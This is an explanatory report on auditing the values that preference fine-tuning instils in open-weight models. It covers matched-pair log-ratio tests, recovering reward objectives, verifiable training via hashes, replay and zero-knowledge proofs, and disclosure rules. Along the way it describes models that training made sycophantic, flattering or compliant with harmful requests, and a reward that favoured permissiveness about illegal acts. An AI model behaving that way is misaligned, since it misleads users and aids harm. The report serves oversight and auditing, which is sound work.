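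An auditor who reads preference pairs without running the model can get the direction of the training's effect wrong. In one experiment, researchers ran DPO on Olmo's supervised checkpoint using the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, in which the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones. Olmo became less safe, probably because even the preferred answers were far less safe than the ones it would have written before this training. The DPO loss constrains only the answers in the pairs, so Olmo's own safer answers could lose probability.

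*Value Drifts* (2025) found that different training algorithms instilled different values from the same preference data. It also found that supervised fine-tuning mostly set a model's values and that preference fine-tuning seldom changed them. Olmo fits this second finding poorly. A dataset can also change a value that none of its pairs is about. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues) reports that training a model to express certain values can make it more sycophantic.

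### Turning a reward into a list of objectives

Checkpoints from the middle of a stage show the order in which a model's behaviour changed. The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, called Obj-Disco, uses them to approximate the reward as a weighted sum:

reward ≈ w₁ · objective₁ + w₂ · objective₂ + …

Each objective is a short description in plain language, and a language model scores every answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits. Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time:

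1. Collect answers to the same prompts from a series of checkpoints, along with the reward for each answer.
2. Find the prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst.
3. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend. This produces several candidate objectives.
4. Choose the candidate that most reduces the error when added to the sum.
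5. Keep it only if several judge models, given just the description, produce similar scores, and if the average score follows a smooth trend over training.
6. Repeat until the list reaches a length chosen in advance.

For a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one Obj-Disco run gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Auditors hope to find misaligned objectives like the last one. A language-model judge identified at least one in 58.8% of 34 runs. The rate was 44.1% when the method chose from a fixed list of 15 objectives, and asking a language model to list the objectives never worked. The researchers didn't report how often Obj-Disco would find a misaligned objective in a harmless reward.

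According to the paper's summary, the method captures over 90% of reward behaviour. The figure comes from retraining the original model on the discovered objectives and dividing the true reward it earns by the true reward the original training achieved. This doesn't mean these objectives explain 90% of the differences between answers. Suppose a model earned an average reward of 8 before training and 10 after. It would score 80% without any retraining. Adding 100 to every reward, which doesn't affect training, would raise that score to 98%.

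A comparison by human judges is more informative. The judges saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four candidate answers. They chose the answer from the model retrained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, the one from the model retrained on a list obtained by simply asking for it 27.1%, and the one from the untrained model 20.6%. Obj-Disco's list captured part of the reward but left much of the resulting behaviour unexplained.

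Obj-Disco also needs more than most developers release. It found the misaligned behaviour in three of four runs with the full series of checkpoints, but in only one of four with just the first and last. It needs the reward for each answer too, which even Olmo's release lacks for the preference stage because DPO has no separate reward model. An auditor could train a reward model on Dolci or use the implicit reward instead, but the list would then describe that substitute.

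### What the weights would have shown

Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, writes that open data and checkpoints let Goodfire intervene in the training instead of inferring everything from the finished model. Some of the findings needed that access and others didn't:

| Finding | Least evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 obeys some harmful requests when they include a word limit | Finished weights |
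| The DPO stage introduced this behaviour | Finished weights and the supervised checkpoint |
| Safety-related values rose in supervised fine-tuning and fell in DPO | A checkpoint from before and after each of these stages |
| The preferred answers comply with some harmful requests and refuse others | Preference data |
| Certain pairs caused much of the harmful compliance | Preference data, the supervised checkpoint and the training recipe |
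| Safer preferred answers in HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe | Checkpoints from before and after training on that data, and the data |

Anyone with the finished weights could have confirmed the flattery about physics and the stories about fish with a few prompts, but they would have had to know which prompts to try. Comparing the two checkpoints on ordinary text would probably not have helped much, because the behaviours appear only in narrow contexts and a search like Diff Mining finds only what its reference texts bring out.

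With the preference data, an auditor can draw reference texts from every part of the training. They can take a few dozen prompts from each cluster, including the rare ones, and compare how the supervised and DPO checkpoints answer them. The preference pairs suggest what to look for in each cluster, and the answers show whether the model learned it. Where the pairs and the answers differ, as with the refusals in Olmo 2, the auditor should report separately what the data rewarded and how training changed the model's behaviour. To find out whether those pairs caused the change, the auditor would need to repeat the training without them.

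## Turning a stated value commitment into a test

To check a developer's promise about a model's values, an auditor needs to know which answers would break it. Developers seldom specify this in their published promises, so the auditor usually has to turn a general promise into a comparison between particular answers.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI announced a version organised around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

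In Anthropic's constitution for its models, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political topics by default, and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions.

Both documents mainly concern models whose weights are private. Open-weight releases usually come with a model card, a shorter document that describes the model and its intended uses. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) remarks that open developers still aim only for "helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness". An auditor with the weights may therefore have only goals this broad to check the model against.

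Stated values rarely settle which of two answers is better. If someone shares a bad poem and asks whether it is good, a developer committed to both honesty and care could defend either a blunt answer or a gentle one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "Be honest" is "not a complete decision procedure". Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour harder to evaluate.

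Many commitments are defaults that users or businesses can change. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained that a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude change its political defaults. An auditor has to write prompts that leave the default in force. Otherwise, an apparent breach may be something the developer allows.

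The worked examples in the Model Spec, which usually pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one, are the easiest parts to test. In one example, a user asks for help with a tobacco company's business plan. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the unacceptable one first raises ethical questions. An auditor with suitable weights could score both answers immediately. But the developer may have trained on its published examples, so the auditor should write new ones. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the latest examples have obvious answers. A model could get those right without having learned to handle difficult cases.

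### Four kinds of claim

A commitment can concern any of the four meanings of "trained to prefer", and each kind of claim requires different evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "We want the model to favour no party" | Policy documents, internal instructions |
| Training | "We never rewarded favouring a party" | Preference data, instructions to raters, the reward model |
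| Change | "Preference fine-tuning added no party leaning" | The finished model and the reference model |
| Present behaviour | "The model favours no party" | Answers from the finished model |

In most of the Model Spec, OpenAI states how it intends its models to behave. It writes that the spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its models don't yet fully reflect the spec. Finding that a finished model breaches the spec therefore doesn't show that OpenAI misstated its intentions.

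In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that the constitution is a "crucial part" of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Training records could confirm that Anthropic used the document, but showing that it shaped behaviour would require comparing Claude with a model trained without it.

OpenAI also states that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Suppose an auditor finds that preference fine-tuning made a model more likely to end its answers with a question, which keeps people chatting. The developer may have rewarded long conversations, or raters may have liked the questions. The weights could be identical in both cases, so the auditor would need the training records to tell whether the developer kept its commitment.

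### Writing the pairs

Take the commitment "the model favours no political party". An auditor can test it in six steps:

1. Choose which kind of claim to test. Here it is the claim about change, that preference fine-tuning added no party leaning.
2. State the comparison it implies. Training should not have raised the probability of an answer that backs one party more than that of an equivalent answer that backs the other.
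3. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the party they back.
4. Decide how large a leaning counts as a breach, before scoring anything.
5. Compute each answer's log-ratio and subtract one from the other.
6. Average the gaps over all the pairs, then over subgroups such as taxes and immigration.

One prompt might be "The Democrats want to cut hospital waiting times by opening more clinics, and the Republicans want to do it by extending opening hours. Which plan is better?" The first answer is "The Democrats' plan is better because it would help more patients", and the second replaces "Democrats'" with "Republicans'". For each pair, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which party gets which plan, so a preference for clinics over longer hours should cancel out across the set.

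If the plans were the parties' real ones, the auditor couldn't separate a preference for a party from a preference for its policies. Invented plans test only the effect of the party's name, so a second set of pairs could contrast real policies without naming the parties. Training may also have made one name more likely everywhere, as happened with "chocolate", so the auditor should swap the two names in neutral sentences, measure the difference in likelihood, and subtract it.

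This prompt asks the model to take a side, which OpenAI's Spec allows. A different commitment needs different pairs. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, so an auditor of a model with a similar commitment could request a speech for each party and compare a speech with a refusal. With s for an answer's log-ratio, the comparison is

[s(speech) − s(refusal)] for the Democratic request − [s(speech) − s(refusal)] for the Republican request

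A positive result means that training favoured helping the Democrats more.

The mix of prompts should reflect how people use the model. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic estimates that about 575 in every 10,000 US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues, but that users ask whom or what to vote for in only about 1 in 10,000. A test made up only of voting questions would miss nearly all political conversations.

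### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the auditor scores 400 pairs and subtracts the Republican answer's log-ratio from the Democratic answer's each time. The gaps have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of their average is

2 / √400 = 0.1

The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.2 either way.

To choose a margin, it helps to translate the gap into odds. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, a gap of 0.4 makes the odds between them 60 to 40. An auditor who considers that the smallest unacceptable change would set the margin at 0.4 in either direction. Three possible results are:

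| Average gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | Any average leaning is smaller than the margin |
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Training favoured the Democrats, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.90 | Breach |

With only 25 pairs, the interval would extend about 0.8 on either side of the average. An average of zero would then be compatible with a leaning twice as large as the margin, so the auditor couldn't report that the model had passed.

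A percentage score needs the same scrutiny. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, reports that it could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind a score that Anthropic published for three Claude models (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site's own test used 36 pairs, which is too few to confirm a figure like 99%, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

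The calculation for 400 pairs assumes that they are independent. If the auditor wrote 40 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the gaps within a scenario would tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.3 between rewordings, the standard error is

0.1 × √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.19

The interval almost doubles, to about ±0.4. New scenarios are therefore more useful than new wordings for measuring the average, but new wordings are still needed to check that a result doesn't depend on particular phrases.

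### When the average hides a leaning

Suppose the 400 pairs cover four issues equally, and the average gap is 1.2 for taxes, 0.9 for health care, −1.2 for immigration and −0.9 for policing. The overall average is zero because the gaps cancel, even though training favoured the Democrats on taxes and health care and the Republicans on immigration and policing. With 100 pairs per issue, the interval for each issue is at most about 0.4 either way, so all four leanings exceed the margin.

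Leanings can also cancel out between users. If training made a model back whichever party the user supports, a test with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users would give an average of zero. The auditor should include prompts in which users mention their party, and score the two groups separately.

Showing that every subgroup is within the margin takes many more pairs than finding one large leaning. With 100 pairs, an issue could pass only if its average was almost exactly zero. An interval of 0.2 either way on each of the four issues would take 1,600 pairs. The auditor should also name the subgroups in advance, since testing many of them produces false alarms.

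### When training added nothing

A log-ratio gap of zero means that fine-tuning left the odds between two answers where they were. The finished model may still favour one of them, because

log-odds in the finished model = log-odds in the reference model + log-ratio gap

Suppose the reference model was four times as likely to back the Democrats as the Republicans, a log-odds of about 1.4:

| Reference model | Log-ratio gap | Finished model | Added a leaning? | Favours a party now? |
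|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | No | Yes, the Democrats by 4 to 1 |
| 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | Yes, towards the Republicans | No |

In the second row, an auditor who looked only at the log-ratio would accuse the developer of making the model partisan, when training had made it balanced. The auditor should therefore report the odds in both models as well as the change.

Inherited leanings like this are plausible, given the differences Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma before fine-tuning. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms. They estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. The starting model appeared to affect these weights more than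 the preference data or algorithm did.

To test a claim about present behaviour, the auditor also has to sample answers. The finished model may favour one party over the other by 4 to 1 when it chooses between them, but if it nearly always declines to choose, those odds will affect few users. The sampled answers may still be unfair in ways that swapping the parties' names can't detect, such as leaving out an argument that one side considers essential.

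*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard that would cover such omissions. As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve of it. If a developer adopted this definition, an auditor would have to show the answers to supporters of both parties, because log-ratios can't measure how many people would approve.

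### Models trained on written principles

Maiya and colleagues' work is a rare case in which outsiders can compare written principles with the weights trained on them. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately harmful ones. Each constitution contains about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The researchers applied each constitution to chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. A larger model wrote the preferred answers with the constitution in its prompt, and the model being trained wrote the rejected answers without it. After DPO on these pairs, each model wrote 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it to imitate them.

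To measure the effect of training, the researchers gave each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A language model then judged which trait the answer showed. They repeated this 25,000 times before and after training and converted the judgements into a score for each trait. Training raised the scores of the intended traits and lowered those of opposing ones, even though the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. With the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

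This is good evidence that written principles can change a model in the intended direction. However, the judge was the same model that wrote the preferred answers, so it may have detected its own interpretation of each trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

One of their results also shows why an auditor shouldn't infer behaviour from a persona's description. The "flourishing" persona is supposed to tell hard truths. Yet after this training, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. The loving persona caused a similar fall, so the hard-truths principle probably wasn't responsible. With the flourishing persona, Llama's score fell by 3 points and Gemma's hardly changed.

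Maiya and colleagues released the trained weights and the training data but didn't compute log-ratios. The starting models are public, so an auditor could compute them and test whether matched pairs work. For the humorous persona, one answer about filling in a tax form might contain a mild joke and the other an equally long plain remark. The auditor would write such pairs for all 11 personas and score them with all 11 versions of Llama. If the pairs work, the humorous model should have the largest gap on the humour pairs, the poetic model on the poetry pairs, and so on. Guessing would match about one persona in 11.

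The released weights combine the DPO and imitation stages, so this would test the effect of the whole procedure. To isolate the effect of DPO, the auditor would have to rerun that stage. The DPO stage also used two extra terms in its loss, so multiplying the log-ratio by β (0.1) would not give the exact reward.

The pairs should include later turns in a conversation, because a trait can fade. The researchers started conversations with an ordinary answer from the original model and then prompted the trained model with "Tell me more". For Qwen, a classifier identified the persona in the second answer with an F1 score of 0.66 after DPO alone and 0.86 after both stages.

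### Is a value more than a ranking?

Someone could object that matched pairs don't measure values at all. A person who values honesty knows when it matters most, weighs it against kindness and can apply it to new situations, but a model can prefer one prepared answer to another without doing any of this. OpenAI made a related point in its first *Model Spec* (May 2024), writing that objectives "only provide a partial order on preferences" and settle only some clear-cut cases.

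A commitment to a value rules out certain answers, so an auditor can look for breaches without a complete account of that value. If training made a model more likely to praise a business plan that would ruin its user, for example, the developer has breached a commitment to honesty and can't excuse this by saying that honesty is complicated.

Choices can also show how a model weighs one value against another. Murthy and colleagues told models how many stars out of five a speaker would give a friend's cake, then asked which of eight comments the speaker would make. They assumed that the probability of a comment is proportional to exp(α · U), where α is a constant and

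U = w₁ · informativeness + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · impression

The last term measures how well the comment conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing". The researchers fitted the weights to each model's choices. When they told commercial models to prioritise either being informative or making someone feel good, the weights moved as expected. Like any fitted reward, the weights are meaningful only if the assumed formula is roughly right.

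An auditor can also use matched pairs to examine trade-offs. One prompt might come from a hobbyist with a bad business plan, and another from someone about to invest their savings in the same plan. For each prompt, the auditor would compare an honest answer with a flattering one. If the gap in favour of the honest answer is larger for the second person, training made the model more sensitive to the stakes.

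Matched pairs can't show why a model gives the right answer. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn to produce correct answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model might treat the parties evenly in every English test prompt because its training data contained many balanced English answers, but still favour one party in Spanish.

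## What developers would have to disclose

Nobody can check the promise "we never rewarded favouring a political party" from a model's finished weights alone. What an auditor can check depends on what else the developer discloses. The table lists seven steps of disclosure and the question each one lets an auditor answer. The last column follows a hypothetical developer that made this promise, trained its model with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and then trained it further on maths problems.

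| The developer discloses | The auditor can then answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | What does the model favour now? | The Democrats over the Republicans, by 4 to 1 |
| The reference checkpoint | Did later training change that? | Yes, the odds were 2 to 1 before |
| The loss, β and the order of stages | What reward gap does the formula imply? | About 0.07, with β at 0.1 |
| The reward model or grading instructions | Did the scores favour one answer? | Democratic answers scored 0.5 higher |
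| The preference data | Did the raters' choices favour it? | No pair mentions a party |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did the change happen? | Before the maths stage began |
| Evidence that this material produced the weights | Is the record true and complete? | Without it, the developer could have deleted political pairs before publishing |

In the example, the reward model favours one party even though no rater compared political answers. It may have inherited this leaning from the language model it started from, as Christian and colleagues found with other values. Whether the developer broke its promise depends on what "rewarded" means, and the developer should have specified whether it meant the raters' choices or the reward model's scores.

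The formula implied a reward gap of only 0.07 because training stopped early, so the recipe can't replace the reward model.

Small omissions can make a disclosure useless. An auditor needs to know whether the loss divides by answer length and whether it contains extra terms. In the Olmo 3 example, dividing by length changed the inferred reward a hundredfold. If the developer used a reward model, it should publish that model and any penalty it subtracted from the scores, such as one for length. If another language model judged the answers, the auditor needs its exact name and version and the prompt, which serves as the grading instructions. The preference data should include the rejected answers and identify the model that wrote each answer, since four of the 20 models behind Olmo 2's data accounted for much of its harmful compliance.

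### Testing models that stay secret

A developer that refuses to publish its reference checkpoint or reward model could still let an auditor test them using zero-knowledge proofs. These let the developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs.

In the system that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *zkLLMPoT*, a developer first publishes a cryptographic string that fixes a secret checkpoint's weights. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what loss the checkpoint has on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't tune the checkpoint to the test. The usual loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so

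log-ratio = loss under the reference model − loss under the fine-tuned model

If an answer's loss is 42.0 under the secret reference model and 40.6 under the released weights, its log-ratio is 1.4. The auditor can calculate this from the two losses without seeing the reference model.

The prototype took 131 seconds per proof for the main parts of the calculation on a 13-billion-parameter model. At one answer per proof, a test with 400 matched pairs would take about 29 hours. The proofs use a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities. The rounding might hide an effect as small as the 0.02 per token that Kou and colleagues measured for dialects. The proof also covers only the result of the test, so the developer could commit to a checkpoint that was never the real reference.

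*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for reward models. It is intended for marketplaces that pay people according to a reward model's scores, where the operator might secretly switch to a cheaper model. Its proofs show that a score came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and at most about 5 seconds to check.

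The version of the reward model inside the proof ranked two answers in the same order as the original in 93.5% to 99% of cases. The answers in an auditor's matched pairs often have nearly equal scores, so the rankings could differ more often on those pairs. Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that a reward model is unbiased. An auditor could measure its bias by requesting scores for matched pairs, but would still need evidence that the developer used this reward model in training.

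### Did this material produce these weights?

A developer could publish 250,000 harmless preference pairs and leave out 400 political ones. The omission could matter, since 368 pairs were enough to make Olmo 2 1B habitually mention submarines. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders currently have no practical way to verify that a model's published weights came from its published data and code.

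Anyone can rebuild ordinary software from its published code and compare the result with the released program bit by bit. This usually doesn't work for models, because small variations in how the hardware does the arithmetic lead to different weights even when two training runs use the same data. Few organisations could afford to repeat a frontier model's entire training, but preference fine-tuning is a much shorter stage, so an auditor can rerun it several times and compare the models' behaviour.

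If five reruns give Democratic answers an average log-ratio advantage between 0 and 0.2, while the released model shows 0.7, the developer has probably left something out of the data or the recipe. A released model at 0.15 would be consistent with the published data, but also with a small omission whose effect is no larger than the variation between runs.

**Hash commitments.** A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its preference data before training, keep the data private, and show it to an auditor later. If the auditor calculates the same hash, the developer hasn't edited the data since publishing the hash. The developer can also hash each pair separately and combine the hashes in a tree with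 a single hash at the top. It can then prove that one pair belongs to the dataset without showing the others.

A hash published after training proves only that the data hasn't changed since then. Even a hash published before training doesn't show that the developer trained on that file, or that it used no other data.

**Replaying parts of the training.** Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, combine hashes with spot checks. They designed the system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model:

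1. Before training, both sides agree on the base model, the data and the settings, and fix them with hashes.
2. The company records a hash for every update to the weights and regularly saves the complete state of the training run.
3. After the last update it seals the records, which include a hash of the final weights.
4. Only then does a random draw determine which updates to check.
5. The auditor loads the last saved state before each chosen update, repeats the training from there, and compares the result with the record.

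The comparison works only if repeating the training gives exactly the same numbers. Xia and colleagues used deterministic arithmetic to reproduce 2,100 updates exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, though they trained only a small set of added weights.

If a developer tampered with k of N updates and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of choosing at least one altered update is

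1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 updates and 10 checks, that chance is 5% for one altered update, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

Hidden preference pairs can be hard to catch in this way. At 128 pairs per update, 400 pairs fit into four updates. In a run of 2,000 updates, the auditor would need to check about 875 for a 90% chance of hitting one of those four. If the developer had scattered the pairs one by one across 400 updates, 11 checks would be enough. The auditor's chances are somewhat better than these figures suggest, because each check also repeats the updates between the saved state and the chosen update.

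Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by concentrating on updates with unusual losses or unusually large weight changes. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the cheating consisted of skipping updates. They didn't design the method to detect harmful data that a developer openly committed to, so an auditor of values would have to read the data to find it.

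*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records a compact fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data at every update, and replays about 1% of the updates. This added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model. The method caught nearly every attempt to swap, add or remove data on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

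Their record also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data. This works better for a claim such as "we didn't train on this benchmark" than for one such as "we never rewarded partisanship", because rewording a political answer changes its hash. The practical version of the system requires some trust, because it relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program.

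**Secure hardware.** Some chips have a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner can't change. The chip signs a report on which code ran there, and the code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. As Zingg and colleagues point out, the public then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Researchers have shown this to work only for small models and for fine-tuning, which limits audits of preference fine-tuning less than audits of pretraining. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the load on the secure hardware by fine-tuning on ordinary chips, recording hashes during the run, and rerunning only selected parts in the sealed area.

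Zero-knowledge proofs of training would let a developer prove that it trained on certain data without showing that data to anyone. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every training update, including the calculation of how each weight should change. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights is the natural place to start, because the rest of the model stays fixed.

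The computation that proofs require is still the main obstacle. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per update for an image-recognition network. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take about three weeks, and language models are generally much larger. *OVIG* (2026) likewise describes current proofs as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

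*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. This would suit preference data well, because an auditor could ask how many preferred answers endorse a party without reading any of them.

All of these methods except retraining need the developer to prepare before training starts. After training, outsiders can only test the weights for signs that the model learned from a given record, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule this out. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the released model with a reference checkpoint to look for traces of particular prompts, but the method needs answers that a program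 can mark right or wrong, and doesn't directly extend to preferences.

The methods also need to scale much further. Xia and colleagues reached 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026).

### What developers publish now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Of the five companies whose main model had open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Only IBM released its training code, and only about half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and what each stage optimised. For the others, an auditor would have to guess the order of the stages before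 calculating anything.

None of the 100 criteria mentions preference data or reward models by name. One covers the instructions a company gives people who produce new training data, but only for the five largest sources, which may not include its raters. A company could therefore score well without disclosing anything about what its raters preferred.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of these criteria to 41 model releases, with a cutoff in late August 2026. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 criteria, and none met more than 10. The 14 releases with substantial access to data and code averaged 16.1. Documentation didn't reliably improve from one release to the next. In 24 such comparisons, the score fell 11 times and rose six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 5, then 4, then 3. An auditor who finds gaps in a model's documentation therefore can't assume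 that its predecessor's documentation still applies.

Islam and Zaman left out preference fine-tuning to concentrate on pretraining. An auditor therefore can't learn from either survey how many developers disclose their preference data. A survey based on the seven steps in the table above would fill that gap.

Zingg and colleagues count preference pairs and reward models' training data as part of a model's data. In October 2026, they classified Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 4 as having open weights but closed data and training code. For these models, an outsider has the fine-tuned weights and sometimes those of the base model.

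Olmo, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 are classified as fully transparent. But a model can earn that label if its developer publishes a large share of the training data. Preference data is a tiny share of the total, so it could still be missing, and an auditor should check for it separately. Apertus's developers had a language model score some of its training answers against a published document, the Swiss AI Charter. An outsider can read the charter, though the language model could have interpreted it differently than they would.

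*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. They averaged 97% for architecture and 48% for training and data, and only seven had full documentation of how their developers selected and cleaned the data. The study warns that a model fine-tuned by another company may keep the base model's abilities but lose its documentation. An auditor may then not know which model to use as the reference.

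The Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI acknowledge in their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that nobody can reproduce a model's training without the data and code. They present open weights as a way for outsiders to find discrepancies between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour.

### What the rules require

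The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Open Source AI Definition all deal with disclosure, but none requires a developer to publish its preference data or reward model, or to make any commitment about a model's values.

The EU AI Act is the law that comes closest to requiring developers to disclose what a model was trained to prefer. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of the training process, what the model should optimise for, and where the training data came from, and give it to regulators on request. A regulator could learn that a developer used DPO on ratings from contractors, but the developer doesn't have to tell the public.

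Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic information about its design and use, are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the largest open-weight models probably exceed. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

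Under the EU's AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template covers every stage of training, including alignment, but a developer can complete it by describing the types and main sources of data, without publishing any preference pairs. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the EU's code of practice for these models, say that the Act requires little public transparency from model developers. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare for regulators, but doesn't require them to.

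California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing these risks and a report with each new model. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its framework. This prohibition is a check on public commitments about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover a promise to treat political parties evenly or to avoid flattery.

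*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the governor's request, recommended a broader approach to transparency, "trust but verify", that includes independent evaluations and legal protection for the people who carry them out. That protection would help outsiders publish unwelcome findings, but it wouldn't give them the preference data.

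The Open Source AI Definition, from the non-profit Open Source Initiative, is more useful to an auditor. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data, including how people labelled it, for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. For a model with preference fine-tuning, these disclosures should reveal the loss, β and the instructions to raters. The developer can still withhold data that it has no right to share, and Zingg and colleagues consider the definition's approach to data too loose. The definition is also voluntary, and a developer that calls its model "open-weight" doesn't claim to meet it.

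### The case against fuller disclosure

Preference data can expose private information about raters and users. A rater who compares hundreds of political answers reveals their own opinions, and prompts from real users may contain names or medical details. Removing identities helps, but Zingg and colleagues describe the automatic removal of personal information as imperfect. Removing identities can also make the data harder to audit. If auditors can't tell which choices came from the same rater, they can't find out whether a few people with strong views dominated the data. Privacy is therefore a good reason to restrict access to individual records, but a weak reason to withhold the instructions to raters or overall statistics.

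Publishing ratings could expose trade secrets, because high-quality ratings are expensive and a competitor could train on them for free. Zingg and colleagues also point out that suppliers of private data are unlikely to agree to publication, and that open data makes it easier to sue a developer, because anyone can search it for copyrighted or personal material. They report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data.

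Neither worry justifies secrecy about everything. A competitor gains little from learning β or the order of stages. Wan and colleagues argue that the large differences between companies reflect choice more than necessity, and IBM's score of 95 partly supports them. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reasons to demand information about a model's training, so a company with mostly individual customers might not find the same openness worthwhile.

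The direct burden on developers seems manageable. The reference checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the developer already has it. Checking and documenting the data takes more work, particularly if the developer kept poor records. Recording every update adds noticeable overhead to training, so it makes most sense for a company that expects people to doubt its claims.

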